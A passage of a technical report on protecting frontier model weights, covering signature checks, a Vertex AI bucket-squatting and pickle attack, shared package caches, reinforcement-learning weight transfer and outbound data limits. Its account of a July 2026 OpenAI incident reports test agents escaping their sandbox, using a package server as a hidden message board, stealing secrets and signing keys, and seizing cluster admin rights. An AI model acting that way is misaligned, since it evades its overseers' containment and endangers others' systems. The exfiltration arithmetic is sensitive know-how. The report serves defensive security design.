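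Modelstamp took 3.3 seconds to check a 1 GiB file and ran at 307 to 312 MiB/s at all the sizes tested. At that rate, a single machine would need about an hour and three quarters to check 2 TB.

Dhekne also tested eight ways of tampering with a model or its manifest. Modelstamp rejected four and accepted four, as its design predicted:

| Tampering | Result |
|---|---|
| Changing the model but not the manifest | Rejected |
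| Changing the digest in the manifest | Rejected |
| Replacing a signed model and manifest with unsigned ones | Rejected |
| Signing a replacement with an untrusted key | Rejected |
| Replacing both the model and an unsigned manifest | Accepted |
| Changing the model's description in an unsigned manifest | Accepted |
| Signing a replacement with the trusted shared key | Accepted |
| Restoring an older model with its valid manifest | Accepted |

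The main reason not to use Modelstamp's optional signatures between accounts is that the same secret key creates and checks them, so every receiving account would need a copy. An intruder in the evaluation account could then sign altered weights that the inference account would accept. OMS avoids this when the lab signs with a private key and gives the receiving accounts only the public one.

### Pickle in the Middle

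Hadad (2026), in *Pickle in the Middle*, showed how an attacker could replace a model after a customer uploaded it with Google's Python library for Vertex AI and before it was loaded. The study comes from Unit 42, the team behind ModeLeak. If the customer didn't choose a bucket, the library built a bucket name from the customer's project ID and region. It checked whether a bucket with that name existed but not who owned it.

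Bucket names are unique across Google Cloud. An attacker who knew the project ID could therefore create the bucket first, in their own project, and let any Google Cloud identity read and write there. The attacker needed no access to the customer's project, but the attack worked only if the customer didn't already have a default bucket in that region.

Vertex AI read the model about 2.5 seconds after the upload, so the researchers wrote a program that reacted to each new file automatically:

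| Time after upload | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.8 seconds | The attacker's program detects the model |
| 1.4 seconds | The program replaces it with a malicious file |
| 2.5 seconds | Vertex AI reads the malicious file |

The program finished with a second to spare. The test model was only 601 bytes. The attack might be easier with a large model, because a frontier checkpoint consists of many files and an attacker could replace the first ones while the customer was still uploading the rest.

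When the customer deployed the model, Google's serving container opened the file with a loader based on pickle, which ran the hidden code. The code sent the researchers an access token for the identity that runs deployed models. With this token, they could read files from the customer's other deployments in the same Google-managed tenant project, including a complete model with its trained weights. They could also list the datasets and table names in the customer's data warehouse and see who had access to the datasets. The tenant project's logs contained the names of Google's internal clusters and container images.

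Unit 42 reported the flaw on 5 March 2026. On 31 March, Google added a random value to the default bucket name in version 1.144.0 of the library. Version 1.148.0, released on 15 April, also checks who owns the bucket. Customers run the library on their own machines, so they have to install the new version themselves. Both fixes concern the upload and don't reduce what someone with a stolen serving token can access.

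A signature check at loading would have stopped the malicious code. If the customer had signed the model before uploading it, the replacement wouldn't have matched the manifest, and the attacker couldn't have signed a new manifest with the customer's key. The serving container would have had to check the signature before opening the file and reject any unsigned model. A check at upload wouldn't have helped, because the file was still genuine at that point. The customer in the test used a ready-made container from Google, so adding the check would probably have meant building a custom one.

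But the signature would not have kept the model secret, because the library had already uploaded it to the attacker's bucket, where the attacker could keep a copy. For a frontier lab, that would probably be the worse loss. To prevent it, the lab has to control where its software sends the weights, for example by always specifying its own bucket, as Hadad recommends.

### Limits of a valid signature

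A valid signature shows that a particular identity approved a file and that nobody has changed it since. Signing doesn't encrypt the file, so anyone who can read a signed checkpoint can also use it.

A signature also does not show that the model is safe. If an intruder in the training account alters the weights before the lab signs them, the altered version gets a valid signature. GitHub similarly warns that users must still judge the contents of signed software for themselves.

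The check also depends on the signing key staying secret. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI, covered under package caches, exposed signing material. After such an exposure, a lab has to replace the trusted public key on every receiving machine and sign its released checkpoints again. Until then, receivers can't tell an intruder's signatures from the lab's.

A file can also change after the check. In Kliukovkin's design, the verified weights sit on a disk that other programs in the same deployment may be able to write to, even if the model server has read-only access. If the server crashes and restarts, it reads the weights from that disk again, but the download program doesn't repeat the check. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking immediately before loading, which shortens the time between check and load but doesn't eliminate it.

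Finally, an intruder who controls the receiving account can turn off the check or replace the trusted public key. Signature checks protect the account from tampering that happened elsewhere, such as in the release account or a cache, but not from someone with administrator access to the account itself.

### Moving named objects only

A signature can restrict which files the promotion job moves, although it doesn't restrict who can read a file. The manifest for a release should list only the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, because the checkpoint's folder in the training bucket may also contain the optimiser's state, training logs and notes on the data. The program that issues the job's credentials can take the paths from the signed manifest and grant access to those files alone.

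This works even if the checkpoint has hundreds of files. OMS can represent the whole manifest with a single digest, so the approvers can sign one short value and the job can accept that value as its only input.

Checking for a release signature also guards against a mistake in the job's permissions. If an administrator lets the job read the whole training bucket, the job will still reject the 397 checkpoints that have no release signature. To get one of those, an intruder would have to take over the job or find a way to sign with the release key.

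## Package caches and other services that both sides use

A release account and a narrow promotion job can close the direct path between training and evaluation. But running a checkpoint also requires a container image, software packages, credentials for the storage it loads from, and somewhere to send its logs. Labs often provide these through central services. If one service supplies both training and evaluation, an intruder may be able to cross from one to the other through it, without touching the path that the weights take.

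### What each service connects

The connection matters most when a receiving account can write something that training later reads.

| Service | What a receiving account may be able to write | What training later reads |
|---|---|---|
| Package cache | New packages, or different contents under an existing name | Code that its jobs install and run |
| Container registry | Images, and the tags that point to them | The images its jobs start from |
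| Build and deployment system | Source code, build settings, requests to start a job | Finished programs and job settings |
| Secrets store | New values for stored keys, passwords and addresses | The credentials its jobs log in with |
| Log and monitoring service | Log entries, including text from the model under test | Dashboards, alerts, and summaries by AI agents |
| Shared file system | Test results, datasets, scripts | Any file that a training job opens |

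An altered package or image runs with all the permissions of the training job that uses it. An intruder who plants one therefore doesn't need permission to read the training bucket, because the job already has it.

With a secrets store, reading is usually the bigger danger. Suppose the example lab's policies give the evaluation account no access to training, but both sides keep their credentials in one store. An intruder who finds the credential of a program that reads the training bucket can then read all 400 checkpoints.

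Build systems pose both dangers. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that they hold credentials for package, model and container registries as well as for production machines. A single build system may build images, publish packages, export checkpoints and deploy models.

Researchers at the security company Wiz found several of these connections in SAP AI Core, a platform companies use to train and run models. Wiz's *SAPwned* (July 2024) describes how they started as an ordinary customer whose code the platform blocked from its internal network. After getting around that restriction, they found several services that required no login. The log service's settings contained keys to the bucket where it kept its logs. Six file shares held customers' code and training data. A deployment server gave out credentials that could read and alter SAP's internal images and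 packages, and also let the researchers make themselves administrators of the whole cluster. SAP fixed the flaws by May 2024, and Wiz reports that no customer data was compromised. Wiz argues that better protection of the internal services could have kept the break-in a minor incident.

### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, describes a setup that many labs would recognise. Training and evaluation jobs ran in isolated containers in one research environment. The models in them worked as agents with tools such as a command line, and could install software from Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI hosted itself. Many containers had no internet access of their own, but Artifactory did because it had to fetch packages from public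 registries. Many jobs logged in to Artifactory with the same credential.

That credential was enough to connect jobs that OpenAI meant to keep apart. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file. Other agents found and answered such notes, and the package server became a message board. By late June, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation were using it to exchange commands and credentials. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that responders traced suspicious traffic to the board on 27 June but decided that the evaluation could continue.

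After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, which wiped the messages, and removed the shared credential from new jobs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had set up a new board by 8 July, using requests that needed no login. The research model behind most of this activity had been in training while the first board was in use. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded improvised communication of this kind, which cleaning the server could not undo.

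The models got past the controls around Artifactory by exploiting flaws in its software that were unknown at the time. Much of the reporting concerned what they then did to Hugging Face, but they also got a long way into OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, agents obtained:

- administrator rights over a Kubernetes cluster that supported the research environment's virtual machines
- tokens for OpenAI's cloud identity service, its secrets service and its build system
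- 956 stored secrets, including Artifactory's master keys and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool

They also created public entry points in OpenAI's cloud environment, which may have exposed a small part of its internal infrastructure to the internet.

Two other events show how a cache can pass an intruder's work on to somebody else. On 9 July, an agent began an attack that replaced a trusted container image in the cache with one of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that any job ran the replacement, but a job that requested the trusted image by name could have received it. On 19 July, a second internal model found the key that Artifactory used to sign login tokens (not a key for signing checkpoints) and used it to become an administrator again. Earlier agents had stolen the key and left a copy in a part of the cache that anyone could read without logging in.

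OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the example lab, which can copy a 2 TB checkpoint in an hour, an intruder with the right credential could have taken five checkpoints in that time.

### Whether the agents reached any weights

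OpenAI doesn't say whether the agents could read model weights, or whether they did. It says the incident didn't affect customer data or how its products worked, but doesn't say the same about weights. It gives only a few examples of the 956 secrets and doesn't describe how the compromised cluster was connected to the storage that held checkpoints.

The report describes no attempt to find weights, and the agents were mostly trying to pass their tests. The cluster that runs test environments may also have no route to the training bucket. But an intruder would use tokens for the identity and secrets services to look for such a route, so the lack of a reported attempt doesn't show that the weights were out of reach.

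Outside reviewers haven't settled the question either. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, published their own analysis, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The agents became cluster administrators six days after that period ended.

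OpenAI also doesn't say whether training and evaluation had separate cloud accounts. The incident is strong evidence that a shared service can connect isolated jobs, but weaker evidence that it can connect separate accounts, because an intruder would also need a credential or a planted file that works in the other account. A shared secrets store or package cache can supply either.

### Finding every copy

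By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that all jobs involving the research model's family were shut down, and it had locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped training and inference for the model and for others derived from it. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) announced in an update to its first disclosure that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. The next day it identified and shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had little traffic.

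OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed "available copies" from their original research locations, and began rekeying them, which normally means encrypting the files under new keys so that the old keys no longer open them. It doesn't explain why the last checkpoint took six days longer to find than the others, or whether there were copies it couldn't remove.

Each of these measures works only on copies that the lab knows about. In the example lab, the 3 approved checkpoints may each be stored in the training, release, evaluation and inference accounts. That makes 12 copies, before anyone counts backups, the disks of inference machines, or versions converted to lower precision. A lab needs an inventory that records, for every copy:

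- the checkpoint's digest and the model it came from
- the account and location, and the key that encrypts it
- the person responsible for it
- any service that is running it

The promotion job can add an entry each time it releases a checkpoint, but it won't record a copy that a researcher makes inside the training account, so the lab has to search for those. Digests can be used to find exact copies, but not converted or fine-tuned versions. Searching by size is less precise but still works, because few other things in a storage account take up 2 TB. A separate search of running model servers would catch a checkpoint that somebody loaded months ago and forgot, even one that gets few requests.

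A thief could also use the inventory to find the copies. Receiving accounts should therefore be able to report their copies to it but not read its other entries.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first blocked the research environment's access to Artifactory, then removed the server from that environment. It deleted the private links to its web cache, a service that let some jobs read web pages, and at first denied all outbound network access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company also removed other "potentially vulnerable shared services" and reduced standing privileges. The new design is meant to prevent a break-in at one supporting service from giving access by itself to the internet or another internal network.

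The remaining services have to be isolated, restricted or replaced. High-risk jobs run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, and OpenAI is adding controls to stop a job or a compromised service from changing its own network limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists encryption and tighter access controls for the checkpoints of Astra, the company's next major model. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

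The changes interrupted training. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a large training run remained on hold until 28 August.

A lab that makes the change before an incident can do it with less work by giving each side its own package cache and image registry. Both sides can receive the same reviewed software from a common source, but each job should have its own credential that only lets it read from the cache and registry. Some registry software can already do the copying. *Experience Deploying Containerized GenAI Services at an HPC Center* (2025) describes a registry at Sandia, an American national laboratory, that can automatically mirror images between network environments. The mirroring must only copy images outward from the reviewed source. If the evaluation registry also copied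 images back, it would create the same problem as a two-way replication rule.

Secrets and logs need the same separation. Training credentials don't belong in a store that the evaluation account can query, and the monitoring system's credentials should be kept where neither side can reach them. Logs can go to a central service if the accounts can only add entries and no training job acts on the logs' contents.

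### Whether to cut tests off completely

Some security specialists think separate caches aren't enough. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads Accenture's cybersecurity business, told Alspach that "you need true air gap so that these agents can't jump" (*Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). In the air-gapped setup Alspach describes, tests would run on dedicated machines with no physical connection to the internet or other systems.

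OpenAI allowed some access because it wanted to give agents a usable computer, and some tasks required them to install packages or read web pages. The internal package server was itself a security measure, because containers could use it instead of contacting public registries directly. Testing a model without ordinary tools may also underestimate what it can do for a user or attacker who has them.

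Removing access can encourage the behaviour it is meant to contain. OpenAI found that its agents probed their surroundings most when the tools or internet access they expected were missing. The first agent it describes attacking Artifactory, on 8 May, was working on a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. This is a better reason to check that each task can be completed offline than to leave a connection open, because an agent on a disconnected machine may search just as hard but has far less to find.

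Jobs can get most of the packages they need in advance. Participants at an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) favoured build jobs that first download everything they depend on and then lose outbound network access. An evaluation could start the same way, with a fixed set of packages. The agent could not then install an unusual library partway through, but this would be a small loss for most tests.

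*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a similar setup that NIST used for evaluations. Outside teams submitted programs in containers, and virtual machines kept those programs from reaching local or internet data while they ran. The physical host was still connected to NIST's wider network, so the isolation relied on software rather than an air gap. The submitted programs also weren't frontier models trying to escape.

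Systems behind an air gap still need supporting services. SUSE, a software company, tells customers with disconnected systems to keep local copies of container images and deployment files. If training and evaluation share those services behind one air gap, an intruder can still cross between them, so they also need to be separated from each other. An air gap around OpenAI's whole research environment might have protected Hugging Face, but the agents could still have attacked the package server and the cluster it ran on.

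*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft, separates systems in a similar way inside a disconnected network. It puts the systems that need direct access to weights in weight enclaves, which are isolated zones with minimal, signed software. AI models run their experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves, so an agent that breaks out of the computer it controls is still outside the enclave that holds its weights.

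For tests that ask a model to attack software, a disconnected environment with packages loaded beforehand is worth the inconvenience. OpenAI's new rules are slightly less strict. They bar high-risk jobs from reaching the internet directly or through another service, but allow cached web content where a task needs it. For routine coding tests, a read-only cache that training doesn't use is probably sufficient.

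## Reinforcement learning, where new weights are sent throughout training

Reinforcement learning needs new weights on other machines every few minutes or hours, so two people can't approve every promotion as they could if a lab released one checkpoint a month. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing a bug, and a program scores each attempt. The trainer then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Rollout workers, the machines that run the current model to produce the attempts, need the new weights soon after the trainer changes them.

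### Why labs separate the trainer from the workers

Training and generating attempts suit different set-ups. The speed of arithmetic usually limits training, while the speed of memory limits text generation (Chikhi, Zuin and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning*). If a lab alternates between the two jobs on the same machines, no new attempts arrive while the trainer works. Generating attempts takes more than 70% of the total time, according to *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), so labs often give it a separate and larger pool of GPUs.

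The two pools can be far apart. *RL over Commodity Networks* (2026) considers GPUs spread across several cloud providers, university labs or regions, connected by links of only 1 to 10 gigabits per second. The workers may then be in another account, or even another company's.

Workers that fall behind produce attempts with old weights, which can destabilise training. The coding-model company Poolside sends new weights every two steps and rejects attempts more than ten steps old. Cursor, which makes a code editor, sends new weights after every step, and its workers can switch to them in the middle of an attempt.

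Figures that Jiang and colleagues cite for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, imply that each training step takes nearly four hours, which means about six updates a day. A smaller model that computes for 50 seconds between updates would need about 1,700 a day. A person could approve six updates a day but would have no basis for judging them, because nobody has tested the new weights and only about 1% of the values that workers use have changed.

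The standing connection between the trainer and the workers is therefore part of the training method. vLLM (2026), an open-source program for running language models, sets it up once, before training begins, and reuses it for every update.

*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes sending weights to the workers and returning attempts and scores to the trainer. Because the trainer acts on the returned data, an intruder on a worker can influence the model by sending false attempts or scores. A lab can reduce this risk by calculating the scores on the training side, as Chikhi and colleagues do, and by accepting attempts only as plain data, never as pickle files.

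Two people can approve the training run as a whole, since nobody can usefully approve each transfer. Their approval can specify the run, the worker account and an end date, and the channel can give access to only that run's weights. In the example lab, an intruder in the worker account would then get the current run's weights but none of the 400 checkpoints in the training bucket.

### How rounding makes updates small

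The trainer changes nearly every weight at every step, but most of the changes are too small to affect the copy that workers run. The trainer stores each weight in 32 bits, while workers commonly use BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) shows that a change to a weight *w* usually alters its BF16 value only if the change exceeds roughly |*w*|/256.

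Near 0.6, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.0039 apart, and one training step typically changes a weight by about 0.000003. A weight that starts in the middle of a rounding interval would need about 650 steps in the same direction before its BF16 value changed. The trainer's precise copy accumulates the small changes until then.

Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of BF16 weight values stayed the same from one training step to the next. Their largest model had 7 billion parameters, but Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in models with up to 671 billion. Hu and colleagues sent only the changed values and their positions, which cut the traffic by a factor of 60 to 101 after compression, with no loss of accuracy in the weights.

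Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* gives similar figures for a frontier-sized model. Baseten, another company that runs models for customers, reports a much smaller update for GLM-5.3, in which about 0.09% of the values had changed.

| Source and model | Full copy | One update | Update as a share of the full copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miahi and Belilovsky, 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 108 MB | 0.8% |
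| Jiang and colleagues, 120 billion parameters | 247 GB | 5.9 GB | 2.4% |
| Baseten, GLM-5.3 | 717 GiB | 1.55 GiB | 0.2% |
| Fireworks AI, frontier-sized model | 1,024 GiB | 20.3 GiB | 2.0% |

Jiang and colleagues got their figure from a deliberately hard test in which 3% of the values changed. In the early steps of real training, they found that 0.6% to 1.2% of the values changed.

Workers in these systems don't receive the trainer's precise copy of the weights or the optimiser's state, so an intruder on a worker can't resume the training run exactly.

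### Direct transfer between GPUs: Laguna

Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a trainer and workers on separate pools of GPUs that share a fast network. Every two steps, the trainer's GPUs send the new weights directly to every worker's GPUs, without routing them through a bucket or the machines' main memory. Training continues during the transfer.

Such networks can move even a full copy of the weights in seconds. For a model with about a trillion parameters, Hu and colleagues list at most 20 seconds for the checkpoint engine built by Moonshot, the Chinese lab behind the Kimi models. The vLLM project reports 7.53 seconds for moving Kimi K2 from 32 training machines to 16 inference machines with eight GPUs each.

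Researchers keep trying to shorten these times because, in many systems, both pools stop until every worker has the new version. *When Shards Fly* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a production system in which GPUs spent up to 27% of the run time waiting for weights. Their own method, from November 2026, updates a model with 30 billion parameters in 335 milliseconds. In a system that waits for every worker, an intruder who controls one worker can halt the run by never finishing an update.

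A compromised worker in Poolside's design can read the weights in its own memory and each new version that arrives. The transfer doesn't create a store of older versions that the worker could search. The training method doesn't require the worker to write anything except the attempts it returns.

The network is the weak point, because the worker has a route to the machines that hold the trainer's weights, optimiser state and credentials. Poolside's transfer uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card moves data into or out of another machine's memory. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) explains that in some RDMA systems, one machine can read or write the other's memory without any action by the other's processor. If the trainer opened its memory to such reads, an intruder on a worker could copy whatever the open region contained, and software on the trainer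 might not detect this. It would be safer for the trainer to write into the workers' memory and keep its own closed. Poolside discusses speed and stability rather than intruders, so this assessment is inferred from the design, not from a test.

### Shared storage: PULSESync

Miahi and Belilovsky's system, PULSESync, has no direct connection for weights. The trainer publishes them to shared storage and the workers pull them:

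1. After a training step, the trainer compares the new BF16 weights with the previous ones. It writes the changed positions and their new values to an update file and compresses it.
2. It uploads the update with a SHA-256 digest of the complete weights that should result, then adds a marker to show that the upload has finished.
3. Every 50 steps, it also uploads a full copy in the background.
4. A worker that is one step behind downloads the update, overwrites the changed values and computes the digest of its complete weights.
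5. If the digest doesn't match, the worker starts again from the latest full copy and applies every later update in order. New workers, and workers that missed an update, do the same.

The update contains the new values themselves, not the differences between old and new. Adding differences could introduce rounding errors that build up over a long chain of updates, whereas overwriting the old values reproduces the trainer's BF16 weights exactly.

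On a 400-megabit connection, a worker with the previous version of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 3.9 seconds to update, compared with 280.8 seconds to load a full copy. The digest accounts for 0.8 seconds in both cases because it covers all the weights, however small the update. In the example lab, 64 machines would have to repeat their 31-second check after every step. Jiang and colleagues instead put a digest on each piece of the update and make a check of the resulting weights optional. Checking only the pieces is faster but can miss an error already present on the worker.

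A compromised worker can read whatever its storage permission covers. PULSESync keeps the last 100 updates and at least 10 full copies, which an intruder could use to rebuild as many as 108 versions of the model. Someone who has the newest version would learn little more from most of the others, because more than 97% of the weights are the same even 32 steps apart. A permission that also covers other training runs is a greater danger. A worker needs only the latest full copy of its own run and the updates since then, so the lab can move everything else to a bucket that workers can't read.

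Workers don't need write access to the weight store. If one has it by mistake, PULSESync's signed manifest lets the other workers reject an altered file, but an intruder could still use that access to delete files and stop the updates.

Workers can't reach the trainer through the weight path, since both sides connect only to the storage. But the trainer may also have no record of who is reading the weights. Baseten, which uses a similar design, says a new group of workers can join without any change to the trainer. Access to the weights then depends on the storage permissions, and the storage logs are where to check for an unexpected reader.

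### Updates over ordinary cloud storage: Composer 2

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this approach with a much larger model and workers run by another company. Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, and Fireworks AI ran the workers in the United States and Europe. After each training step, Cursor's trainer uploaded the weight changes to a shared Amazon S3 bucket, and each group of workers downloaded them and rebuilt the weights. Cursor says an update is "a handful of gigabytes", and Fireworks AI says distributing a new version around the world takes a few minutes.

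Each update builds on the one before it, so a damaged file would spoil everything after it. Fireworks AI's instructions therefore call for a full copy at the first step and every 20 to 30 steps after that. Its update format uses Adler32 checksums, which detect accidental damage, but an intruder who can write to the bucket could alter a file and calculate a matching checksum. A lab using this format should add a signature, as PULSESync does.

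A compromised worker can read full copies of the run's weights and the updates to them, as in PULSESync, but it doesn't need to write to the bucket and has no direct connection to the training cluster. In Fireworks AI's *RL Rollouts with Your Own Trainer*, the customer requests attempts through the same kind of interface as an ordinary application. The attempts can come back in the responses, so the workers don't have to open a connection to the customer's systems.

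However, Cursor's weights were on machines that another company controlled, so their secrecy also depended on that company's security. According to Fireworks AI, training and production traffic shared one pool of GPUs. An intruder who broke in through the user-facing service might therefore have found Cursor's unreleased weights.

Cursor also tested the model during training by automatically sending selected checkpoints to evaluation machines. A lab that does the same loses its approval step for evaluation as well, unless it approves the series of tests in advance.

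### Comparing the three designs

| | Direct transfer (Laguna) | Shared storage (PULSESync) | Outside provider (Composer 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a compromised worker can read | Current weights and each new version | The same, plus stored versions that its permission covers | The same as PULSESync, outside the developer's own accounts |
| What it can write | Attempts | Attempts, and stored files if the lab allows it by mistake | Attempts, and stored files if the lab allows it by mistake |
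| Route to the trainer | Shared fast network | None through the weight path | None through the weight path |

Shared storage is better for isolation, and Jiang and colleagues' tests suggest that it need not be much slower than a relay, in which the trainer sends updates directly to one worker machine, which passes them to the others. With 120 billion parameters and 3% of values changed, an update took 24.5 seconds through storage and 22.6 seconds through the relay. The gap was wider at a trillion parameters with 5% changed, where the relay was 1.36 times as fast. Both methods were much faster than sending a full copy, which took 87.5 minutes for the trillion-parameter model between two AWS regions, compared with 150 to 300 seconds for an update.

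These results apply to clusters in different regions. Inside one data centre, a direct transfer can deliver the full weights in seconds, so a lab that transfers them through storage there gives up more speed than it would between regions.

### Where to put the account boundary

The lab can put the account boundary between the trainer and the workers. An intruder on a worker then starts in an account with no access to the training bucket, and the lab can use GPUs wherever they are available. But unreleased weights cross the boundary throughout the run. This placement suits shared storage better than direct transfer, which would require the fast network between the GPUs to cross the boundary too.

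Alternatively, the boundary can enclose both the trainer and the workers, leaving outside only the sandboxes, the confined environments where the model's tools run. The model's commands go out and the results come back as text, so no weights have to cross the boundary. AWS's *Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar setup for customers who train its Nova models, with the trainer in one private network and the customer's own systems running the tasks in another. For training in SageMaker, AWS also lets customers host the agent, the program that connects the model to its tools, on their own infrastructure.

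This second placement protects best against the model itself. During training, the model runs commands it has written, often thousands of times in parallel, and some attempts will go wrong unexpectedly. If the model breaks out of a sandbox, it is still outside the account that holds its weights, as with the SL5 standard's weight enclaves.

The sandboxes also need limits. Cursor runs each sandbox in a separate virtual machine and sends all its internet traffic through a proxy that restricts what it can request. For tools that depend on services outside the sandbox, such as code search, Cursor runs a separate copy of its product's backend. If a lab used the production backend instead, or let the sandboxes share the trainer's package cache, the model would have a way around the boundary, like the one OpenAI's agents found in a shared package server.

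A boundary around both pools also encloses many more machines. Poolside used two to three times as many GPUs for its workers as for its trainer, so the boundary would enclose three to four times as many GPUs as the trainer alone. All of them would have to be on infrastructure the lab trusts with its training data, which rules out spare capacity at an outside provider. A worker inside the training account may also have a service identity that can read all 400 of the example lab's checkpoints, while a separate worker account with access to one run could read only that run's.

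For a frontier model, it is safest to use both boundaries, with separate accounts for the trainer, the workers and the sandboxes. The trainer publishes to storage that the workers can only read, and the sandboxes exchange only text with the workers. A lab that needs direct transfer for speed will probably have to keep the trainer and workers in one account. It can still give the workers a role with no access to the training bucket and keep the sandboxes outside that account.

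### Small updates and limits on outbound data

Small updates weaken an outbound limit, which caps how much data can leave an account in a given time. This is an inference from the studies above, which measured updates to save bandwidth and did not examine theft.

Suppose the example lab's worker account can send out 100 GB a day. An intruder would need 20 days to steal a full 2 TB copy, but after that they would need only the changes to keep it current. At six training steps a day, Miahi and Belilovsky's results suggest that less than 2% of the weights would change from one day to the next. A daily update would be around 40 GB, well within the limit, so the intruder could follow the model for the rest of the run.

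The intruder doesn't have to send every update, because a single file can contain the latest value of each weight that has changed since the last theft. Many weights change repeatedly. By the tenth update in Hu and colleagues' test, 72% to 77% of the changed weights had already changed in an earlier update. The intruder can therefore send less data by waiting a few days than by sending each day's changes separately.

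An intruder might avoid the 20 days by getting the base elsewhere. If the run started from a checkpoint that the lab had already released to evaluation, the intruder could use a copy stolen from there. If it started from a public model, the intruder could download the base, although the first update would be large if the developer had trained the model further before reinforcement learning, as Cursor did.

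The limit still protects a model that has never left the lab, but a lab that has already had a copy stolen should not rely on it. That lab has to find and remove the intruder before continuing the run, because a limit low enough to block the theft of later weight changes could also block the workers' normal traffic.

Small updates can help the defender too. If the trainer sends only changes, the lab can set a much lower limit on what leaves the training account. The regular full copies keep that limit high, since each one sends another 2 TB across the boundary. A machine on the workers' side could instead build each new full copy from the previous one and the updates. PULSESync already supplies the digest needed to check the result, so the full 2 TB would need to leave the training account only once per run.

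## Outbound limits, one-way links and sealed loading

Anyone with an administrator's credentials can change the policies, roles and storage keys that protect a checkpoint. Some physical and cryptographic controls keep working even when the wrong person has those credentials. A lab can cap how fast data leaves a site, or install a link that carries data in only one direction. It can also encrypt the weights so that only approved software on approved hardware can decrypt them.

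### How long a stolen copy takes to leave

A 2 TB checkpoint is 16 trillion bits. Dividing that by the connection speed gives the time an intruder needs to send it out. The last column of the table uses five and a half hours, roughly the time between the first alert and the shutdown in OpenAI's July 2026 incident.

| Outbound limit | Time to send 2 TB | Share of the checkpoint sent in 5.5 hours |
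|---|---|---|
| 10 Gb/s | 27 minutes | All of it, 12 times over |
| 1 Gb/s | 4.4 hours | All of it |
| 100 Mb/s | 1.9 days | 12% |
| 10 Mb/s | 18.5 days | 1.2% |
| 1 Mb/s | 185 days | 0.12% |

A model with most of its weights missing is useless. With outbound traffic limited to 1 Mb/s, the lab therefore has months to find an intruder, so slow detection matters much less than it does at 1 Gb/s.

The limit also applies to legitimate traffic. At about four bytes of text per token (the unit in which a model writes), 1 Mb/s carries some 31,000 tokens a second, which is plenty for a research team but far too little for a popular public service. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many AI providers, processes roughly 25 trillion tokens a day. If a tenth of those were output, the output would come to 10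 TB a day, as much data as five of the example lab's checkpoints. No single model accounts for all that traffic, but a limit high enough for a fifth of that output would let an intruder take a checkpoint in a day.

Thiergart and colleagues make an outbound limit central to their draft SL5 standard. They say the models have to be much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and that a lab needs other controls where they aren't. Their main case is a lab whose models do AI research internally, on a network with no publicly reachable services. That case doesn't cover an inference account that answers requests from the internet.

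A lab can free up capacity under the outbound limit by sending less data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning from its responses, combining results before sending them, or sending only an experiment plan for a less capable model outside to carry out.

An intruder could also shorten the transfer to 46 days by storing the example lab's model at four bits per weight instead of sixteen, which reduces it to 0.5 TB, probably with some loss of quality. If the lab kept copies at four sites, each with its own 1 Mb/s limit, an intruder who had broken into all of them could finish in the same time by taking a quarter of the model from each. The lab should therefore base the limit on the smallest copy worth stealing and on the combined capacity of all exits.

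Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft. A cloud customer doesn't own the network equipment, so they can't install that hardware. The nearest substitute is a proxy in a separate account that the receiving accounts can't administer, but its limit still depends on permissions.

### The promotion exception

Promoting a checkpoint means moving the same 2 TB that a thief would have to move. At a limit of 1 Mb/s, the transfer would take six months, and finishing within an hour would require about 4,400 times that speed. The lab therefore needs an exception to the limit for promotions, and an intruder who can trigger or share that exception is no longer constrained by the limit.

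If the lab opens a 10 Gb/s link for one hour to send an approved 2 TB checkpoint, the link can carry 4.5 TB, enough for a second complete checkpoint. Limiting volume works better here than limiting time. The device could let 2 TB through and then drop back to 1 Mb/s. An intruder might still send a different checkpoint in place of the approved one. The receiving side would detect the wrong digest only after the weights had left, so the fast link should lead to one fixed destination that the lab controls.

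Someone also has to be able to switch the exception on. If they do it with a software command, the hardware limit is only as secure as the account that can issue that command.

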